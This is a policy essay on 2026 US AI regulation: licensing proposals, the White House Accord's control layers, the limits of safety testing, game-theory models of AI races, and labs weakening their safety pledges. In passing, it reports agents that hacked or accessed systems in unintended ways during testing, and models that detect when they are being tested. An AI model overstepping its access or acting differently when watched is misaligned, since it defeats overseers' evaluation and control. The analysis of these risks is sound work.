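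In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the United States move from requiring disclosure to requiring permission. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says disclosure was the right policy then because it would produce the evidence for better laws. He thinks that evidence has now arrived, mainly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and that biological risks may soon follow.

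Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk in any of these areas unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents.

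Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, which is sensible, since an official who can block a product can also favour its competitors. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress contains a strong safeguard, because the government would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. But that also makes the bill milder than aviation law, under which a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the regulator approves it.

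The essay welcomes the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, as a step in the right direction. The order tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

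The order differs greatly from Amodei's proposal. Its test covers only hacking, developers can decline to take part, and the relevant section rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The details were still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to President Trump asking the administration to publish the scheme.

### Aircraft, drugs and models

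The comparison with aircraft is apt in several ways. Passengers can't inspect an airliner, and people on the ground never agreed to have it fly over them, so the law doesn't rely on customers to demand safety. As with frontier models, only a few companies build large airliners, and a single failure can kill hundreds of people. Regulators can also act after a product is in use, as when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019.

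But aircraft certification depends on knowledge that AI developers don't have. Engineers know how metal fatigues and engines fail, and have a century of crashes to learn from. American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can support such a figure by testing and analysing the parts. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI model. Unlike an airliner, a model can also gain new abilities when a user phrases a request differently. Aircraft designers mostly worry about weather and wear, whereas a model's safeguards have to resist people who keep looking for ways round them. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

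AI developers also release new models every few months, whereas a new airliner can take five years or more to certify. Even a one-year test would keep each model off the market until it was obsolete.

The comparison with drugs is better in one respect. Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms, and approve dangerous medicines for people who are sick enough to need them. Amodei's proposal, as outlined in the essay, has the government judge only whether the risks are acceptable. Under that test, a model that finds software flaws for defenders would look just as dangerous as one that helped only attackers. But a drug trial can count side effects because they mostly fall on the people who take the drug, while a trial of an AI model would not include the victims of a biological attack.

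Amodei knows that approval can be too slow. In the same essay, he complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he calls for faster approval of medicines developed with AI. He treats AI itself differently because its dangers are new and arrive quickly. That is a coherent position, but a regulator will find it hard to write good tests for new and fast-changing dangers, and may well be slow as a result.

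The aviation analogy also supports stricter rules than those Amodei emphasises. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. The AI accidents of 2026 happened during testing, so a regulator that followed this example would supervise tests as well as releases. The state laws already do a little of this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

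The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Private evaluators who depend on AI developers for business could come under similar pressure to approve what they test. Amodei would have the government inspect these evaluators, but that helps only if the inspectors understand the tests.

### The White House Accord

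On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The other three were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

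1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers both misuse and accidents. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the layer's references to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and its promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise responds to the summer's accidents, which involved several of the companies that signed. It is more useful than the state laws in one respect, because it applies to a break-in that hurts nobody.

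The Accord sets no figure for harm, no deadlines and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may make sense later.

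The outside auditor is the most valuable part of the Accord, because an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means a company that intended very little could pass. The Illinois audit has the same limitation, but Illinois law at least lists the subjects that a framework must cover, protects the auditor's independence and makes the company publish the report.

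For Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, much of the Accord repeats what state law already requires or soon will. It adds the board committee and the outside check, though Illinois will also require audits starting in 2028. This overlap doesn't settle whether the Accord slows anyone's AI development.

### Can a test show that a model has crossed the line?

A developer has to judge in advance whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of 50 deaths, and no test measures that risk directly. A test might show that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists, but to judge the risk of deaths, somebody also has to estimate every other step between an attacker's intention and a catastrophe.

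The state laws also specify how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. In the invented example of biological attacks, a model without safeguards raised the chance of a successful attack in any year from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The model adds 400 expected deaths a year, far more than 50, but the chance that it contributes to any attack in a given year is well under 0.1%. Two honest developers could disagree about whether this is a material risk, and the law would not show which was right.

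Rare accidents are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that an agent attacks outsiders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without an attack. If customers then run the agent a billion times a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 attacks. The test runs also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI's agents behaved very differently under its customers' set-up, and models can sometimes detect a test.

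Tests are much better at showing that a dangerous ability exists than that it doesn't. If a model fails to write a working exploit for a new flaw, it may still be able to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it too little time or lacked the right tools. This is why Anthropic applies its lower biological safeguards to some models as a precaution, without having established that they need them. That is a reasonable policy for a developer, but a government that wanted to block a product on the same basis would have to defend its decision in court without proof that the product was dangerous.

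Lawmakers have relied on training computation partly because people can count it. The states include the computation that a developer uses to refine a model after its first training run, so a developer can't stay below the limit by dividing up the work. But the count is a weak indicator of danger, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. The law requires the department to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

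Reporting deadlines have a smaller version of the same problem. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the EU's Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

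Uncertain measurements do limited harm under a disclosure law. If a developer underestimates a risk but publishes its reasoning, other people can challenge it, and overestimating a risk usually just creates some unnecessary work. Under a law that requires permission before release, the same errors could keep a useful product from the public or let a dangerous one through, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a judge that a model was dangerous, so a model whose safety was in doubt would normally go on sale. Such a model would have to wait under rules like those for airliners, which require the manufacturer to show that its product is safe.

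## How does rivalry lower safety effort in theory?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he "would prefer" a slower pace, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and infer that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the remarks came from separate panels, and Amodei was agreeing with Hassabis's milder remark that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, rather than answering the question about a pause. Still, both men said publicly that they would prefer to move more slowly.

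### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. They might instead be in a coordination game, where each side wants to do whatever the other does. Take the two developers that must decide whether to spend six more months on testing. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them:

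| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 |
| It releases and its rival waits | 4 | 2 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 |
| It waits and its rival releases | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing is better whether the rival waits (4 against 3) or releases (1 against 0). In the coordination game, a developer that is sure its rival will wait also waits. If it thinks the rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth *p* + 1, so it waits only if *p* is above one half.

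The Davos remarks fit both games, because in each game every company would rather all companies wait than all release. To tell which game applies, one would need to know whether a chief executive would be tempted to carry on in secret if all rivals had paused.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, which corresponds to *p*. The others are a large shared gain when everyone is careful, a large shared loss when nobody is, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, and a small gain for one that cheats. Each of these four changes a row of the table. For example, if some customers stayed loyal to a developer that waited alone, so that it got 0.5 instead of 0, it would wait whenever *p* was above one third.

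### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the numbers in such a table from a simple model that later papers still build on. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to its safety level *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

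A team whose own AI works gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is large, a team that drops all its precautions still rarely overtakes a more capable one.

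Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*. Now let one of them reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so turning a loss into a win gains *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
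- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now has an extra chance ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose by it. They stop when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they choose complete safety. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

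The number of teams affects the downside of cutting a corner but not the gain. With five teams, a team would have won anyway only one time in five, so it bears the downside of its own carelessness only one time in five.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose safety level *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams are completely safe, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

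It is tempting to think that the teams would be more careful if they knew more about one another. In this model the opposite is true. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
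| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The most capable team possible is only as careful as it would be if it didn't know its own capability, and every other team is less careful.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the level of risk depends on how far the leader is ahead. The runner-up can overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. At *e* = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. The average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

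Adding teams usually raises the danger. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams is usually the better policy, along with building trust between those that remain.

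These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which hardly anyone believes about today's systems. If dropping every precaution created only a 10% chance of disaster, two teams with *e* = 1 would both drop them all, because the risk would be too small to outweigh the better chance of winning. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore get less care than a very dangerous one, although the chance of disaster in this example is still lower (10% instead of 50%).

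### Racing at a loss

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety work harms a team only by setting it back in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety, a choice that *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the safety-performance trade-off. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

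If the same total budget is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is awkward for competition policy, which usually favours more firms.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and that otherwise it brings whoever built it a prize of 20. Building it is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −30. A firm that races with an even chance of winning expects −23, the average of −16 and −30. Dziuda gives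 the same reason in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Tan reached a similar result when the shared loss no longer affected each developer's decision. Economists normally expect firms to delay a risky, irreversible investment when the potential loss grows, because waiting lets them avoid it. Here, a developer that waits can still suffer the loss because its rival can cause it.

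The invented example keeps the danger fixed at 30%, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it depends on how many firms are racing. If enough firms dropped out, the rest would spend a larger share on safety, and going ahead would become worthwhile for them again. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number they can make it safer, because firms have money for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power works like a budget cut, so it could make AGI more dangerous when few firms compete.

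The model could also explain why some chief executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. All three make sense for a firm that is racing at a loss and would like everyone to slow down. But a firm that didn't believe its own warnings and wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow might behave much the same way.

A firm that can credibly promise to go slower also gives its rivals less reason to hurry, and everyone can end up better off. Neither model so far captures much of how this works over time, because the firms never observe a rival slowing down, so they can't respond to it.

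### When would a company stop on its own?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that observe each other. Each advances at the same steady speed until it chooses to stop permanently. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, there is some risk at every moment that further progress will set off a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. This risk comes from the more advanced company. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have already built.

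Suppose that a month of development raises a company's future profits by 4%, and that a month of its rival's development lowers them by 3%. (These numbers, and the others below that use months, are invented.) When both develop, each gains only 1% a month. What a company wants then depends on the monthly chance of disaster:

| Monthly chance of disaster | If the rival has stopped | If the rival will never stop | What both would prefer |
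|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Both continue |
| 1% to 4% | Continue | Continue | Both stop |
| Above 4% | Stop | Continue | Both stop |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a coordination game. The danger of the technology and the gain from a lead therefore determine which game the developers are in. People who disagree about the danger will disagree about the game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

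In the coordination game, the companies need no agreement to stop if each can see immediately when the other stops. Suppose the danger grows as the technology advances and has just reached 4% a month. A company that stops knows its rival will see this, will no longer gain enough from continuing, and will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race never goes past this point. But both companies would have preferred to stop when the danger was 1%, and competition kept them going until it reached 4%.

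A 4% monthly chance of disaster is very high, since it amounts to about 39% over a year. The invented profit figures aren't extravagant. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than doubled since the previous summer, which is growth of roughly 10% a month or more. Revenue isn't profit, and much of the growth would have come without newer models. But if even half of that growth depended on them, a selfish company would accept a considerable risk of ruin to keep it.

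### Slow news and distrust

When a company stops, its rivals don't notice immediately. Until they do, they keep advancing while its technology stands still, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a rival that would never stop, whatever it saw. They call such a rival irrational, but one that sincerely believed there was no danger would behave the same way.

Suppose the danger is 5% a month and companies discount future profits by 2% a month. According to the formulas in *Racing to Ruin*, racing until disaster is worth about 17 months of current profit. Stopping is worth 50 months if the rival stops at once and only 10 if it never does. A company should therefore stop first if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will follow immediately. If the rival takes time to notice, the company needs more trust:

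| Average time before the rival notices | Chance that the rival is willing to follow needed to justify stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 2 months | 20% |
| 6 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 37% |
| 24 months | 57% |
| 50 months | 100% |

With an average delay of more than 50 months, neither company would stop first even if it trusted the other completely, so both could go on racing until disaster struck. With a shorter delay and full trust, the race always ends. It still ends later than it should, because each company would rather see the other stop first. Faster news makes it end sooner.

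The trust needed in most rows is fairly modest because the danger is so great, which is mildly encouraging if the danger really is that great and developers know it. When news is slow, somewhat less trust can be enough if both companies plan to stop on the same day. With a 24-month delay, such a plan can hold if each company thinks there is at least a 49% chance that the other is willing to stop, though at that level of trust neither would stop first. If trust is too low for companies to stop either first or together, every equilibrium ends in disaster, which is why Fudenberg and Koh consider distrust more damaging than slow news.

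Faster news about a rival can even do harm. Suppose both companies plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on briefly to check that the other really stopped, and the sooner it will find out, the less it loses by doing so. In one of the paper's examples, each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If one unit of time is a year, a plan to stop together works as long as news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. With faster news, the plan fails. The companies will show restraint again only if news takes less than about seven months, because stopping first then becomes worthwhile.

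These results assume that stopping removes the danger. If an existing model remains dangerous, a company has less reason to stop. It should then weigh the profit from another month of progress against the permanent risk that month adds. Suppose it gains 2% a month by continuing, and each month of progress adds 0.1 percentage points to the monthly risk. If the existing risk is 1% a month, the added risk reduces its expected future profits by 3.3%, so it stops. If the existing risk is 5%, the same addition reduces them by only 1.4%, because the higher existing risk already makes later profits less likely, so it continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

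### Slowing down without stopping

Real companies can slow down, see what happens and speed up again, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace the frontier, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

In this model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can at top speed. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the most advanced AI model. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time. A company can race at top speed or keep pace with safety research.

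Take the same invented profits, 4% from a company's own month of progress and −3% from its rival's, and let safety research advance at half of top speed. Assume also that the danger is constant once a company gets ahead of safety research. If both start level with it, the results are:

| Monthly danger beyond the safety threshold | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Lasting restraint is impossible |
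| 0.5% to 2% | Both race, or both pace themselves |
| Above 2% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not |

Racing gains a company only half a month of extra progress each month, so both cutoffs are half of what they would be if pacing meant making no progress. The lower cutoff is 0.5%, half of the 1% a company gains when both advance, and the upper cutoff is 2%, half of the 4% it gains when it advances alone.

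Restraint is possible in this model at a much lower level of danger than when stopping was final, though the two models define danger differently. This is because the companies can retaliate. Each can pace itself as long as the other does, and race forever if the other ever speeds up. A company that cheats then gets a brief lead, followed by a dangerous race. Repeated interaction can let people escape a prisoner's dilemma in this way without a law or contract.

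In the middle range, both companies would prefer to pace themselves, but each has to expect the other to do the same. A company therefore can't bring about restraint by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because companies give up less by keeping pace with it. If it advances at three-quarters of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.25% and 1%. But if the leading model is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present. So companies that could have restrained themselves early may be unable to do so later.

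Secrecy also weakens restraint, because a company that cheats can build a lead unseen while its newest models are still in internal use. If models stay secret for six months and safety research advances at half of top speed, the cheating company is three months ahead before its rival can react. With the same invented profits and a discount rate of 2% a month, companies can sustain pacing at a danger of 1% a month if models stay secret for less than about 24 months. At a danger of 0.6% a month, the limit is about four and a half months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals discover cheating.

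This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams take more risks when they know more. The results differ because each team in the older model chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives it a reason to take more risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can hold back as long as its rival does and race if the rival cheats. Information about a rival's capability is therefore most useful to companies that have already agreed, even tacitly, on how fast to go.

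Together, the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh imply that self-interest alone can restrain companies if a disaster would ruin them too and they believe this. The danger must also be large compared with what they gain from speed, they must find out fairly soon what their rivals are doing, and each must expect the others to respond in kind. The companies in the model ignore harm to everyone else, and restraint would be easier if they cared about it.

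### What the conclusions depend on

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the basic mechanism as now familiar to economists and tries to estimate its size. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people in a race may also be less calculating than the firms in a model. But even perfectly calculating firms would behave differently if some modelling assumptions were wrong.

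All of these models assume that a disaster hits every competitor. If it ruined only the company that caused it, a firm could avoid the loss by staying out of the race, and the result that firms race at a loss would disappear. Other companies would also take more care. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the losing teams do as well after a rival's disaster as after its success, the equilibrium safety level becomes 1 − *e* + μ/*n*. With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. At *e* = 1 it stays at 80%, because those teams hate losing so much that they gain nothing from surviving a rival's disaster.

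A disaster such as a deliberate epidemic might also hurt outsiders without ending the developers' profits. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model would then lose nothing from the disaster, so they would always race. The model's hopeful results therefore apply mainly to a loss of control severe enough to destroy the industry, and much less to misuse.

The assumption that safety slows development is reasonable for some precautions and doubtful for others. If precautions did not slow development, every team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues would choose complete safety, and adding competitors would do no harm. Reliability that customers notice may help a company win, whereas filters that block honest biologists do not. The theory is therefore more convincing for misuse safeguards and slow, expensive testing for rare failures than for everyday reliability.

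Drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, even though, like AI developers, they want to reach the market first and precautions slow them down. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. On this view, rivalry lowers safety effort most where those pressures are weak.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. If researchers need the newest models to learn how to make them safe, slowing frontier development would also slow safety research, so companies would gain less from holding back.

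The last assumption is that the winner takes all, or nearly all. Askell and colleagues point out that coming first is not always an advantage. Later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may have no finish line. If second place is almost as good as first, enmity (*e*) is low. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives complete safety with five teams and μ = 1 when *e* is 0.2 or less. Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models are about four months behind suggests that leads in AI are short, which makes first place less valuable. But a developer with a short lead has little room to be careful if it wants to stay ahead.

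A race can still lower safety without a final winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both companies earn profits at every stage, and they race whenever the danger is low enough. Having no final winner mainly makes cooperation easier, because the companies keep competing and can punish cheating later. If progress became so fast that one developer could pull permanently ahead, its rivals could no longer sustain voluntary restraint by threatening to race later.

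## Has competition in fact made developers cut safety work?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the theory on people recruited online. They paired the participants, and each played a company racing their partner's. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

Each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie split them. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback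 rises with the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

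The rules of the game may help explain the first result. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins, and can expect about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. The incentive to choose Unsafe once is therefore almost the same in both groups.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. When the race was level and a participant had last chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. People who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result is fragile. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other), and the estimates point the other way for people who had just chosen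 Unsafe while their rival chose Safe.

The experiment's results are hard to apply to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play rivalry caused. The unsafe option paid more in each round, so a person playing alone might often have chosen it too. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike the shared disasters in most theories of AI races. The experiment does suggest checking whether real developers relax their precautions after a competitor does.

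### What developers promised

Safety frameworks are useful evidence because developers publish successive, dated versions. By 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all added provisions about their rivals to their frameworks.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends some of its measures for the whole industry, and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The measures are fairly demanding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a rule that Google DeepMind will release a model with dangerous capabilities only after an internal body has approved a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are adequate.

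In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause therefore lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but requires it to keep them more protective than the competitor's.

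Anthropic made the largest change. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models got ahead of the necessary safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the first policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

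The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
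| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is the two-developer problem. A promise that lapses there restrains a company least when its rivals are pressing it hardest.

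Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and the old policy's highest levels required safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. In other statements, Anthropic cited competition more directly. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

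Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on rivals. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws, and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He expected that models might soon need protection against hackers working for governments, and that Anthropic could not provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years. He thinks pausing alone, while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, would mostly have looked like crying wolf. But competition is still part of his explanation, because he allows that such a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same.

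None of this shows that Anthropic did less safety work. Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace, has not yet arisen. The rewrite also added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open retreat to a promise the company would later break quietly.

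### The claim about nine companies out of twelve

A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes a broader claim without naming a study. It says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted".

The numbers match those in METR's report of December 2025, which found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 safety policies that companies had published. But METR counted only which policies contained thresholds, and did not find that all nine companies had moved them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also studied 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but they graded the contents against 65 criteria.

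The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this "moving goalpost", which is probably the source of the phrase "moving the goalposts" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

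The caption seems to combine the two findings. All four companies are among METR's nine, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nine of 12 companies had thresholds at the end of 2025 and four of those nine had weakened a pledge to pause by the following summer. The pledges mattered; in its earlier framework, for example, Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. But the institute reports only that some of the four companies cited competitors' behaviour as a condition.

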